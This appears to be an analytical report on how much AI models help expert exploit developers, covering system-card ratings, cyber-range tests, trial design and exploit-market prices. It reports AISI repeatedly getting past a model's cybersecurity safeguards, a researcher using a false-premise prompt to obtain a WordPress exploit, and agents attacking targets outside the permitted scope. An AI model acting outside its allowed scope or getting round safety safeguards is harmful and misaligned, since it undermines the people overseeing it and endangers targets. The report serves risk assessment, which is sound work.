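Sol found credible memory bugs and turned some into primitives. In one case it gained a controlled primitive from a bug that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program. But it never produced a full chain on its own. OpenAI says the main bottleneck was "exploit development judgement", which covers deciding which leads deserve serious work, turning crashes into primitives, and ruling out bugs that can only cause a crash.

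XBOW's researchers supplied much of this judgement when they used the same model. VulnLMP and the XBOW chain therefore offer an unplanned comparison of Sol with and without experts, which favours experts using AI. The comparison is loose because OpenAI doesn't give VulnLMP's budget, and XBOW had months of preparation and an earlier chain to draw on. OpenAI also writes that Sol worked within campaigns that were "supervised and redirected over time", but doesn't say whether people or software did this. If people did, Sol fell short in VulnLMP even with some human help.

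#### Did OpenAI miss the risk?

OpenAI's rating was right by the company's own definitions. OpenAI had also made some allowance for expert use, treating chained exploit development as dangerous enough to block for users outside its vetted-access programme.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found ways around OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of these workarounds let Sol carry out long exploit-development tasks. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal more.

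None of the card's cybersecurity tests paired Sol with human exploit developers, so OpenAI didn't measure how much an expert gains from the model. Experts helped test the safeguards by trying to get past the filters, but nobody measured whether Sol helped them build exploits faster. Irregular and AISI also tested Sol's hacking ability with the model working alone.

For biology, OpenAI lists "directly uplifting experts" as a concern, and one of the possible Critical capabilities it is preparing for would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Its cybersecurity thresholds have no equivalent. Its cybersecurity threat model does include mid-tier states and criminal groups that lack technical skill, but OpenAI judged that Sol's improvements would not necessarily remove that limitation, especially against hardened targets.

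There is a reasonable argument for setting the threshold at what a model can do alone, because a model that needs experts can produce only as many exploit chains as those experts have time to supervise. But that limit offers less protection as each chain takes less of an expert's time. Sol's High rating was accurate for the model working alone, but it was a poor guide to what a good team could do with it.

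In another example soon after, OpenAI's own researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two V8 flaws that an attacker could chain to corrupt memory and escape a sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). The Next Web reports that OpenAI rated that model High as well.

OpenAI's rating changed with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classed as Critical. Gooding reports that Astra autonomously found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems. This also makes Bugcrowd's earlier assessment out of date. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, had described public models as "increasingly useful accelerators for skilled researchers" and not replacements for elite exploit developers. At that time, the best public model had reached full code execution on only two of ExploitBench's 41 bugs.

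### A company network is not a browser

On 1 December, AISI published evidence that supports the Critical rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI had hardened the network and planted no way in, and both models did original security research to get through it.

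The models had some advantages that a real attacker might not have. AISI had turned off their safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. Nobody was defending the network, so a model could try things without the risk of setting off an alarm.

A cyber range is a simulated network, and AISI designs its ranges so that the attacker starts with some access. The test for a full chain doesn't allow that. An attacker in a network moves from machine to machine and can sometimes use a stolen password or a badly configured service instead of a memory bug. If one route fails, the attacker usually keeps control of the machines already compromised and tries another. A browser chain, by contrast, has to cross a fixed series of barriers on one device, usually within seconds, and one mistake can crash the process it depends on.

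Sol's results show that success at attacking a network doesn't guarantee success at developing a full exploit chain. In AISI's tests for the system card, Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simpler company network in 7 of 10 attempts, but it produced no full chain in VulnLMP.

The December result still weakens the case for needing experts. On a range, the model has to choose which weakness to use and find another route when one fails. ExploitBench and ExploitGym leave out both tasks, and people did much of this work in the assisted Chrome projects. GPT-6 Astra can now do both alone on a hardened network, so a team shouldn't count on browser exploitation continuing to need people for them.

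Irregular's FrontierCyber test is closer to exploit development, because models have to find and exploit zero-days in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63 percent of the Easy challenges, 30 percent of the Medium ones and 39 percent of the Hard ones, while Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 percent. Sol's scores in OpenAI's card were lower, at 11, 12 and 5 percent, so Irregular had presumably changed the challenges or the set-up in between. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, which are the hardest, so an expert may still be able to help with those.

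## How uplift to exploit developers could be measured

Neither OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol nor the Chrome projects compared experts with and without AI. A controlled trial could do so by randomly assigning experienced exploit developers to do similar work with or without AI, then comparing the results. Nobody appears to have published such a trial, but there are similar studies of penetration testers (people whom organisations hire to break into their own systems), reverse engineers and programmers.

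### Four quantities

The time ratio is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so a ratio of 2 means people finish the task twice as fast with AI. The difference in completion rate is the share of tasks people finish with AI minus the share they finish without it. A trial needs both measures, because AI may help people finish exploits they would otherwise have abandoned, and an abandoned task has no finishing time.

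Expert hours per reliable chain is the total time experts spend, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of chains that pass a fixed reliability test. If a team spends 400 hours on five attempts and two pass, the measure is 200 hours per reliable chain, even if the two that passed took only 60 hours each. An exploit vendor would probably care most about this number.

Complementarity is the result an expert and AI achieve together minus the better of their results alone. It can fall while uplift, the gain over the expert alone, rises. Suppose an expert alone completes 30 percent of chains. In the earlier five-stage model, if AI gets through each stage 70 percent of the time, it completes 17 percent of chains alone and 44 percent with the expert, so uplift and complementarity are both 14 percentage points. If AI gets through each stage 95 percent of the time, it completes 77 percent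 alone and 88 percent with the expert, so uplift rises to 58 points while complementarity falls to 11.

The time ratio depends on how results from different tasks are combined. Suppose AI makes a one-hour job take two hours and a 100-hour job take 50. The average of the two percentage changes is a 25 percent increase in time, the geometric mean shows no change, and total hours fall by almost half, from 101 to 52. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recommends comparing total hours, because that shows what share of the working time AI saved. This seems right for exploit development too, where one stage can take longer than all the others together.

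### Why a trial needs three groups

Comparing experts with and without AI measures uplift, but it can't show whether the expert was needed. That also requires runs in which AI works alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring harmful uplift in which AI developers would publish scores for all three conditions in their system cards, along with uplift ratios and confidence intervals.

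Yu, Zhang and colleagues came close to this design in *Beyond Automation* (2026). They put 40 people in 20 pairs, matched mainly by penetration-testing experience, and gave one person in each pair a coding agent, Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself. They scored each finding from 1 to 8 points by severity.

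| | People alone | People with AI | AI alone, one run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got a finding on an internal machine | 15% | 65% | No |

Complementarity is about −10 points when measured by score, so the average human partner made the agent perform worse, but it is strongly positive for reaching the internal network. Internal access is closer to what an exploit chain requires, because a chain has to get past security barriers, and accumulating findings outside a barrier doesn't do that.

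But a single run is very little evidence about AI alone. Even if the agent got inside as often as the assisted testers did, one run would have a 35 percent chance of failing. Runs without people are cheap, so a trial could easily include dozens.

Averages can also hide the results of the top testers, who matter most for the claim about professional teams. The highest score, 158, came from a tester working without AI, while the best assisted tester scored 135. The unassisted testers also made 16 findings that no assisted tester did, including one rated Critical and ten rated High.

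### The limit set by unassisted work

Suppose AI speeds up 80 percent of the work tenfold and leaves the other 20 percent unchanged. The whole job is then

1 / (0.80/10 + 0.20) = 1 / (0.08 + 0.20) ≈ 3.6 times faster.

If the 80 percent took no time, the job would be only five times faster. This follows from Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole system.

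Project Zero's Pixel 9 chain took about 18 person-weeks, 11 of which went into turning the two bugs into exploits. If AI had made only that part ten times faster, the whole job would have been a little over twice as fast.

Checking AI's work can also become the slow part. OpenAI announced that models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster than experts. But Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output, the review time alone limits GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6 times. OpenAI's paper puts the gain at 1.12 to 1.39 times once experts also redo the failed tasks. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck in data from 718 companies. Coding agents raised programmers' productivity, but code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so not all of the gain reached the finished software.

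Programming output is therefore a poor measure of the whole job. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, notes that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. He still estimates from his models that the gain to researchers from coding agents is more than twofold, though some of his colleagues disagree.

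The formula describes hours of work, or calendar time when the stages run one after another. When stages run in parallel, as XBOW's did, calendar time depends mainly on the slowest one. A trial should record both hours of work and calendar time.

A stage that AI can't help with limits success in much the same way. Suppose each of a chain's five stages has a 50 percent chance of success, and AI raises four of them to 95 percent but can't help with the fifth. The chance of completing the chain rises from 3 to 41 percent, and further improvement in those four stages can't raise it above 50 percent.

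### Designing the trial

#### Choosing the tasks

The tasks should use bugs that vendors have already patched, so that a leaked exploit does less damage. The fixes and any write-ups must be newer than the model's training data, or the model may have been trained on the answer. Everyone gets the same material, such as the software before and after the fix and a test machine, and nobody can search the web for a published exploit.

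Researchers also need pairs of tasks that are about equally hard. For their reverse-engineering study, *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) wrote two programs with 26 functions each and nearly equal scores on standard measures of code complexity. After the experiment, they found no significant difference between the programs in the results of people who had worked without AI. Exploit tasks are harder to match because one mitigation can add weeks of work, so professionals outside the trial should try them first.

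A full exploit chain takes too long to build in a trial. Organisers could instead give participants some finished stages and two weeks to build a missing one and connect it to the rest. To test bug selection as well, they could offer ten patched bugs for that stage, only some of them useful, and let each participant choose.

#### Switching conditions

A study could have each developer do one task with AI and one without, randomizing both the order of the tasks and which one gets AI. Basque and colleagues used this design, which makes each person's natural speed count equally in the results with and without AI.

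People usually get faster at their second task. Randomising the order spreads that advantage evenly, but other learning effects can remain. A developer who has AI first may pick up a technique from it and use it later without AI, which makes AI look less useful than it is. Developers could also learn less when they use AI first, which would make it look more useful than it is. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomised trial with 52 developers, those with AI help scored lower on comprehension, except when they used it for explanations and not to do the work for them. The simplest check is to analyse everyone's first task separately, though this uses only half the data.

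The AI-alone runs use the same tasks, model and budget. They should include automatic messages telling the model to continue, because such messages changed scores on ExploitBench with no expert involved.

#### Grading the interventions

Researchers can see what the expert contributed by logging every message. Yu and colleagues sorted 1,131 interventions by purpose. In nearly half, the expert told the agent what to do next. In about a fifth, the expert restricted or stopped the agent, and in under 4 percent, the expert corrected a mistake. Two experts labelled the interventions independently, and their labels agreed well.

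For exploit development, the grades should reflect how much technical knowledge a message contains:

0. "Keep going", or restarting a process that has hung.
1. Ending a session that is repeating itself, or asking for a test.
2. Choosing between options the model has listed, such as which bug to pursue.
3. Supplying a technical idea the model didn't have.

Calif's four-word hint would get a grade of 3, and most of what Pedhapati did in April would get a 1. Graders shouldn't know whether the attempt succeeded, because a hint seems cleverer when it worked. The organisers could then restart the model several times from just before each grade 3 message, without giving the hint, to see how often it finds the idea anyway, a question Calif left open.

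#### Testing reliability

An independent checker who does not know which developers had AI runs every exploit 20 times on freshly started machines and passes it if it works at least 18 times. An exploit with a true success rate of 95 percent passes about 92 percent of the time, while one with a true rate of 70 percent passes about 4 percent of the time.

Without such a test, people can look faster by checking less. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer compared AI-written briefs with company filings. When he told the reviewer that the writer's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer skipped seven of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs. When he gave it the true rate, it let none through. The subjects were models, so the result is little direct evidence about people.

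Lijo also weighs speed against failures by dividing the time saved per task by the extra failures per task. If AI saves 40 hours per exploit but ten more in every hundred fail in use, it saves time overall only when each extra failure sets the developer back less than 400 hours. A failure that reveals a valuable zero-day to its vendor could easily set the developer back more than that.

#### Keeping the results safe

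Trials should run on isolated machines that the organisers control, and only statistics and general descriptions should leave those machines. In Yu and colleagues' trial, 15 of the 20 people with AI attacked something outside the permitted scope, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The agent working alone did so 73 times. Organisers also need a plan for reporting zero-days found by accident, since models in ExploitGym often broke in through a different bug from the one supplied.

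### What can go wrong

Researchers should count unfinished tasks when they compare how long exploits take with and without AI. A task still unfinished after 80 hours can be recorded as taking "at least 80 hours" and analyzed with statistical methods designed for incomplete times. If unfinished tasks are dropped and AI helps people complete the hardest exploits, those long jobs enter the average only for the group with AI, which makes that group look slower. Completion rates should be reported alongside the times.

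Models also change faster than trials finish. The organisers can use one version throughout, but the result may be out of date by publication. If they keep the tasks secret, they can run newer models on them later. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) did something similar by giving Basque and colleagues' two programs to nine newer models working alone. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both programs about as well as the top human analysts, within a margin of one point out of seven.

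Studies can also keep up by comparing two models instead of comparing AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup. This design avoids asking anyone to work without AI, which professionals increasingly dislike, but it measures only the newer model's gain over the older one.

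Finding participants may be the hardest part. Few people can build a browser exploit, and many of them have employers who wouldn't want their methods recorded. Paying 42 of them for two 40-hour weeks would cost $672,000 at the $200 an hour Pedhapati charged for his own time.

### How many participants?

Times for this kind of work vary by multiples, so it is easier to work with their logarithms. Let σ be the standard deviation of log time and R the speed-up the trial should be able to detect. With separate groups, a 5 percent two-sided test and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, each group needs about

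n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln R)²

people. A value of 0.8 for σ means that someone one standard deviation slower than typical takes about 2.2 times as long. It is an assumption, and a pilot would have to check it. For a doubling of speed, n is 2 × 7.85 × 0.64 / 0.48, or about 21 people per group.

If everyone works in both conditions, differences between people largely cancel out. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two log times:

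| Speed-up to detect | Separate groups, people in each | Same people in both conditions, total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 62 | 31 |
| 2 times | 21 | 11 |
| 3 times | 9 | 5 |
| 5 times | 4 | 2 |

The bottom row underestimates how many people are needed because the formula assumes that researchers already know how much times vary, which they can't learn from two people. A more exact calculation gives about six people per group, or five in total if each works under both conditions. A handful of professionals would still be enough to detect a gain near the thirtyfold figure that XBOW's six days suggest, but detecting a 20 percent speed-up would take about 300 people per group.

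Comparing completion rates takes more people than comparing completion times, because whether someone finished carries less information than how long they took. Distinguishing a completion rate of 17 percent from one of 44 percent takes about 40 attempts per group.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should aim for rich description of how people use AI, and that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for them. With only five exploit developers, such a description could well be more useful than the average speedup. But whether experts using AI reach full exploit chains before AI working alone depends on how much AI speeds up the experts, and a description won't show whether they are twice as fast or twenty times as fast.

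### Trials of AI help in hacking

The largest randomised trial found for this report of AI help with hacking deliberately left out experts. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to study lower-skilled attackers. The researchers gave half of 157 participants access to 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Participants tried three attack sequences that involved networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On the easiest sequence, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder two, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

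Tasks that nearly everyone fails can't show much uplift. Half of the people with AI also had requests refused because of the models' safeguards. A trial with professionals would need to give them vetted access to the models, or its results would partly measure the effect of the safeguards.

RAND's follow-up shows why the trial should have included an AI-alone group. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with people doing little more than dealing with hung processes. The human trial had ended in January, and by April its main result was a poor guide to the threat.

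Basque and colleagues recruited 24 experts, including people from six security companies, and 24 novices. Each participant reverse-engineered one program with AI and one without, then two researchers graded their written explanations. The team calculated a rate of understanding by dividing each score by the time taken. AI nearly doubled the novices' rate, bringing them level with the experts. The experts gained almost nothing, and some lost time to wrong suggestions, especially about vulnerabilities.

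This is the best controlled evidence against large uplift to experts, but it is old. The participants used models such as GPT-4o in 2024 and 2025, mostly through menu commands for jobs like summarising a function. They couldn't run the program or use a debugger, and they had to explain how to get the secret rather than write an exploit. Doria and colleagues later tested stronger models alone on the same programs. Nobody has tested experts using those models on these programs, so it is still unknown how well the experts and models complement each other.

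| Trial | People | Task | Result for people with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157, below expert level | Three attack sequences | Mostly no significant uplift | Newer models solved all of them |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 penetration testers | Eight-hour network attack | Average score 2.5 times as high | Higher score, but no internal access |
| Basque and colleagues | 24 experts, 24 novices | Reverse engineering | Novices about 98% better, experts little changed | Three newer models matched top humans |

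None of these trials tested professional exploit developers on browser or phone exploits. Some of the experts in Basque and colleagues' experiment may do such work, but the experiment didn't test it. Other controlled studies are even less relevant. *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025), for example, compared 30 first-year students on phishing tasks and reported an 11.6-fold gain in tasks per hour for those with AI.

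Hacking contests offer bigger samples, but teams choose whether to use AI, so differences in their results may partly reflect which teams chose it. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5 percent. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Yet Hack The Box also says that elite teams with AI finished challenges three to four times faster. The small gain in solve rate and the large gain in speed can both be true, because a top team that would solve nearly everything without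 AI can gain only speed.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Experts can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. The best-known evidence is METR's trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial had 16 developers list 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, then randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. The tasks with AI actually took 19 percent longer.

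The developers therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80 ≈ 1.49). If Calif's researchers had misjudged their own gain by the same factor, their two- to fourfold speed-up would be about 1.3 to 2.7 times. The error may differ for exploit work, and Calif compared itself with an imagined team, not with its own unaided speed. But an error of that size wouldn't eliminate the gains the exploit teams report.

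The 19 percent figure is itself uncertain. Lijo reanalysed the data and got a slowdown of 19 or 24 percent, depending on how he averaged. Because nobody did the same task twice, the share of tasks that AI sped up could be anywhere from 3 to 82 percent.

The result is also out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Developers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, though both estimates are compatible with no gain.

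METR (2026) thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers had started avoiding work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. The same problem would arise with exploit developers who supervise several agents at once. Fixed tasks, short trials and better pay would reduce most of these problems.

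### Cheaper evidence

Surveys are the easiest way to measure uplift. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap makes sense if people use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. For exploit teams, a manager who knows how many chains the team finished before using AI may be better to ask than the developers.

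Work logs are better for counting hours and interventions. METR (2026) had a model estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR describes the method as giving an upper bound. One reason is that people use AI to make things they would never have made by hand, as Epoch AI, a research group, notes about similar estimates. This problem would be severe in exploit logs, since an agent may try dozens of bugs that no person would have tried. A company could still use its logs to calculate expert hours per reliable chain if it kept those of failed attempts.

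When one team repeats a task with a newer model, as Hacktron did, the people stay the same, but any improvement could come from the better AI or from practice. To separate these effects, a team that routinely builds exploits for patched bugs could flip a coin before each one to decide whether to use AI. By the earlier formula, 42 bugs would be enough to detect a doubling of speed, if the times vary as much as assumed and the jobs are fairly independent. The result would apply only to that team, but the test would need no outside recruits.

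Even a small randomised comparison can detect a large effect. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a significant gain from AI in reproducing the results of 20 scientific papers, with five participants. All five had written the study and knew when they had AI, so they may have tried harder with it. An exploit team testing itself would have the same weakness, and a company that sells AI tools would also have a reason to want a good result. Registering the tasks and the reliability test with an outsider before randomisation starts could reduce the problem.

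Bounty records are public, and they are hard to fake because a vendor has confirmed each bug. They can show whether a team is making more submissions, or submitting complete chains instead of single stages. They usually omit the hours worked, the failed attempts and how much AI was used, so they can't give a time ratio. A rise in submissions could also come from more people joining or from larger rewards. Vendors could make the records far more useful by asking on the submission form how many hours people worked and what the AI did.

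## What exploit vendors, brokers and bounty programmes report

No trial has measured professional exploit developers, so much of the evidence about them comes from the market they work in. Almost everyone who describes that market has a stake in it. Vendors want customers to keep paying for rare skills, brokers want developers to bring them their best work, and companies that sell AI bug-finders want bugs to look easy to find. Google sees more than most because it runs a bounty programme and investigates attacks, but it has its own browser and AI models to promote.

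### Inside the trade

d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, gives one of the few accounts by someone who works in offensive security. She writes for Margin Research, a small New York security firm, and says many hackers are doing the best research of their lives, far faster than they could before. This is what the claim predicts for the assisted route. But she gives no figures for hours saved or chains finished, and hackers may misjudge their own speed as badly as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

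Her main subject is the "half-day", a zero-day in software that AI models search so heavily that someone else will probably find the flaw soon. A buyer should therefore assume that a half-day won't last.

She adds that many of the best offensive researchers now work for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, where they train models on knowledge that separate firms used to keep private. She expects popular software to be the best material for training, since these researchers know it well. Some of the people who could have kept developers using AI ahead are therefore improving the AI that works alone.

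Exploits were already awkward to sell. According to d'Antoine, customers usually don't specify what they want and can't inspect an exploit before paying, and it can lose value while they decide. AI adds new risks. A customer may think it can produce its own exploits with a model, or buy one that duplicates something it already has, and a rival may find the same bug. She thinks the market for half-days could swing quickly between too many and too few.

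She also warns that an exploit may be useless if its seller found it with a hostile third party's tool. This risk could hold back the teams with the most to gain from AI, because a vendor has to either trust the owner of a hosted model or privately run a weaker open-weight one.

Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, describes a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of zero-day exploits advertised on criminal forums from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32 percent of the adverts and WordPress, mostly its plugins, for 15 percent. macOS accounted for 2 percent, and iPhones were not among the leading products. Some deals closed in under six hours. In a quarter of the adverts, sellers said their exploit worked on current versions, but BI.ZONE offered no independent confirmation of what the exploits could do.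 Teams that build browser and phone chains probably sell most of their work elsewhere, so a rise in their output would be hard to see on these forums.

### Advertised prices and completed sales

In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) argues that people confuse the prices of four different things: a flaw, a working primitive, a complete chain, and access to a target's data. Each has its own buyers and conditions, such as whether the seller may sell it again. A bounty payment and a broker's offer for "an iPhone bug" may therefore be for different products.

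The best-known figures are brokers' offers. ForkLog's *The zero-day market* reports that Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit and up to $5 million for an Android one. These are the most the broker says it would pay for the best possible product, and they don't show that anyone has received the money.

Completed sales rarely become public, but one did because the US government investigated Operation Zero, a Russian broker that sold only to clients outside NATO, and imposed sanctions on it in February 2026. ForkLog reports that a supplier, Peter Williams, stole eight zero-day exploits from a US defence contractor between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to Operation Zero for $1.3 million. That is an average of $162,500 each, about 2 percent of Crowdfense's top offer for an iPhone exploit. The comparison is imperfect because a thief can't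 shop around freely and some of the eight may have been single stages of a chain. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat a price list as a record of earnings.

| Product | Amount | Advertised or paid | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-click phone exploit delivered by text message, to Crowdfense | Up to $9 million | Advertised in 2024 | Ellis |
| iPhone exploit, to Crowdfense | Up to $7 million | Advertised | ForkLog |
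| Android exploit, to Crowdfense | Up to $5 million | Advertised | ForkLog |
| Best exploits, to Zerodium, an older broker | About $2.5 million | Advertised | ForkLog |
| Full chain reported to Apple | Up to $2 million | Advertised in 2025 | Ellis |
| Eight stolen exploits, to Operation Zero | $1.3 million in total | Paid | ForkLog |
| Five-bug Android chain reported to Google | $605,000 | Paid in 2022 | ForkLog |

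Neither Crowdfense nor Operation Zero appears to have said publicly whether its suppliers use AI. A broker has little reason to disclose this, because customers might ask for lower prices if they learned that developers were finishing chains much faster.

### Why the price of a chain says little about AI

In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that serious bugs can't have become cheap to find, because brokers are paying up to $9 million for a zero-click phone chain, and Chrome and Safari exploits trade at $3 million. Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells AI that finds and fixes bugs and so benefits if discovery remains valuable. The prices are also for finished exploits, which take more work than discovery alone.

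Crowdfense's top offers for iPhone and Android exploits were the same in 2024 and 2026, although AI improved greatly in between. AI's effects on price may have cancelled each other out, or the company may not have updated its list.

AI probably has opposing effects on the price of exploit chains. If it helps teams finish more chains, the extra supply should push prices down. If software companies use it to fix bugs and strengthen mitigations, the remaining chains are harder to build and should cost more. Exclusive rights also raise the price, because the developer can't sell the same chain to anyone else.

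A shorter life makes each chain worth less to its buyer, but it also raises demand because buyers need replacements more often. ForkLog says faster updates from Apple and Google shortened the life of exploits and raised brokers' risks in the years when top offers climbed from about $2.5 million toward $10 million. New brokers with more money had also entered the market, so the updates can't explain the whole increase.

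Chains are especially vulnerable to faster fixes, because a chain stops working when it loses any bug it depends on. If each bug has a constant chance of dying each month, and the bugs have average lives of L₁, L₂, … Lₙ, the chain's average life is

1 / (1/L₁ + 1/L₂ + … + 1/Lₙ).

If three bugs each last a year on average, a chain that needs all three lasts four months on average. If AI halves the life of each bug, the chain lasts two months, and a vendor must supply about six chains a year instead of three to give a customer continuous access. Even if the price per chain fell by a third, from $3 million to $2 million, the customer's annual bill would rise from $9 million to $12 million. A vendor would often replace only the stage that stopped working, though, so it might need less new work than these figures imply.

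A seller's break-even price for an exploit chain is C/s, where C is the cost of building the chain and s is the chance of selling it before it stops working. Suppose AI cuts C from $1 million to $400,000, but chains also stop working sooner, which cuts s from 80 to 40 percent. The break-even price then falls only from $1.25 million to $1 million. An outsider who saw prices fall by a fifth could easily miss that costs had fallen by 60 percent.

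If computing budgets come to matter more than skilled staff, as Heelan expects, exploit prices should eventually fall toward the cost of computing. But they could stay high for years after AI becomes good at developing exploits, because governments would still pay for secrecy, reliability and upkeep.

### Two very cheap results

Two security companies have published much lower numbers, and neither is the cost of a full chain.

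#### $25 against $500,000

Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) contrasts that price with about $25 of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra usage. A remote code execution (RCE) exploit runs the attacker's code on someone else's machine. This one took over a standard installation of WordPress, which is software for running websites, without needing a login.

The researcher adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem and told Sol to work for at least six hours with up to four agents. In the prompt, the researcher stated as fact that WordPress contained a suitable flaw, though they couldn't have known that. Sol found a way to read a WordPress site's database. The researcher confirmed that the method worked on a test server and asked Sol whether it could lead to full control. Sol found a way to do this in about four hours.

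This impressive result belongs near the autonomous end of the scale, since the researcher's follow-up question contained no technical idea. But the target was a web server, so the exploit didn't have to get through a renderer, a browser sandbox or a phone's kernel. XBOW's Chrome chain cost about $40,000 in computing, 1,600 times as much as this exploit.

The $25 is a share of a $200 monthly subscription, while XBOW's figure is based on OpenAI's standard rates, so the true gap in computing costs is probably smaller. The researcher also spent the next day untangling the exploit and writing the report for WordPress. At Pedhapati's rate of $200 an hour, eight hours of that work would cost $1,600, far more than the AI. The account describes a success, and we don't know how many similar searches of other software found nothing.

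The researcher reported the flaw to WordPress and didn't test whether a broker would pay $500,000 for it. Calif and Hacktron independently reproduced the whole exploit within a weekend of the fix, which looks very much like a half-day (an exploit for a flaw that already has a patch). If another researcher with an AI subscription could find the same flaw, few buyers would pay that much for it.

#### A V8 bug for $4

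Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports on attempts by seven publicly available models to find a critical V8 bug that wasn't in their training data. The best of the earlier models ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24, about a tenth of the July cost.

Xint sells AI-powered vulnerability discovery, and its test covered a single bug that it already knew was there. An attacker searching for an unknown bug also pays for the runs that find nothing. A V8 bug is at most the first step in a browser chain.

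Finding bugs faster would not save much labour by itself. Project Zero spent about 18 person-weeks on its Pixel 9 chain, and finding the two bugs took under three working days of that, so eliminating that step would have saved roughly 3 percent of the labour. AI would save much more if it also replaced the weeks of studying the code that came first, or if it found so many bugs that the team could choose one that was easy to exploit.

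### Chrome's bounty programme

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says that bug reports of every kind increased gradually in early 2026, and that by March the Chrome team had received more than in all of 2025. Google then changed its reward programme to steer researchers toward bugs that add to what its own AI is finding, and toward reports that its automated system can process easily.

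The reasons were partly practical. Checking one report used to take a person 5 to 30 minutes, sometimes longer. The new system filters out spam and duplicates, runs the proof of concept on the affected versions, and passes the bug to the right developer. Google estimates this saves its developers hundreds of hours a month.

We can't tell from the rise whether professionals became more productive, because Google doesn't divide the reports by the reporter's experience or say how many described real, new bugs. The new rules probably favour experts, because a beginner who points a public model at Chrome's source code is likely to find the same bugs as Google's agents. Experts also sometimes find bugs that are already known, as XBOW did with a bug in one version of its chain.

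Google's use of AI may have affected exploit teams more than the new reward rules did. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. One of the bugs its AI found in early 2026 was a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years. A vendor could have had such a bug in stock for much of that time.

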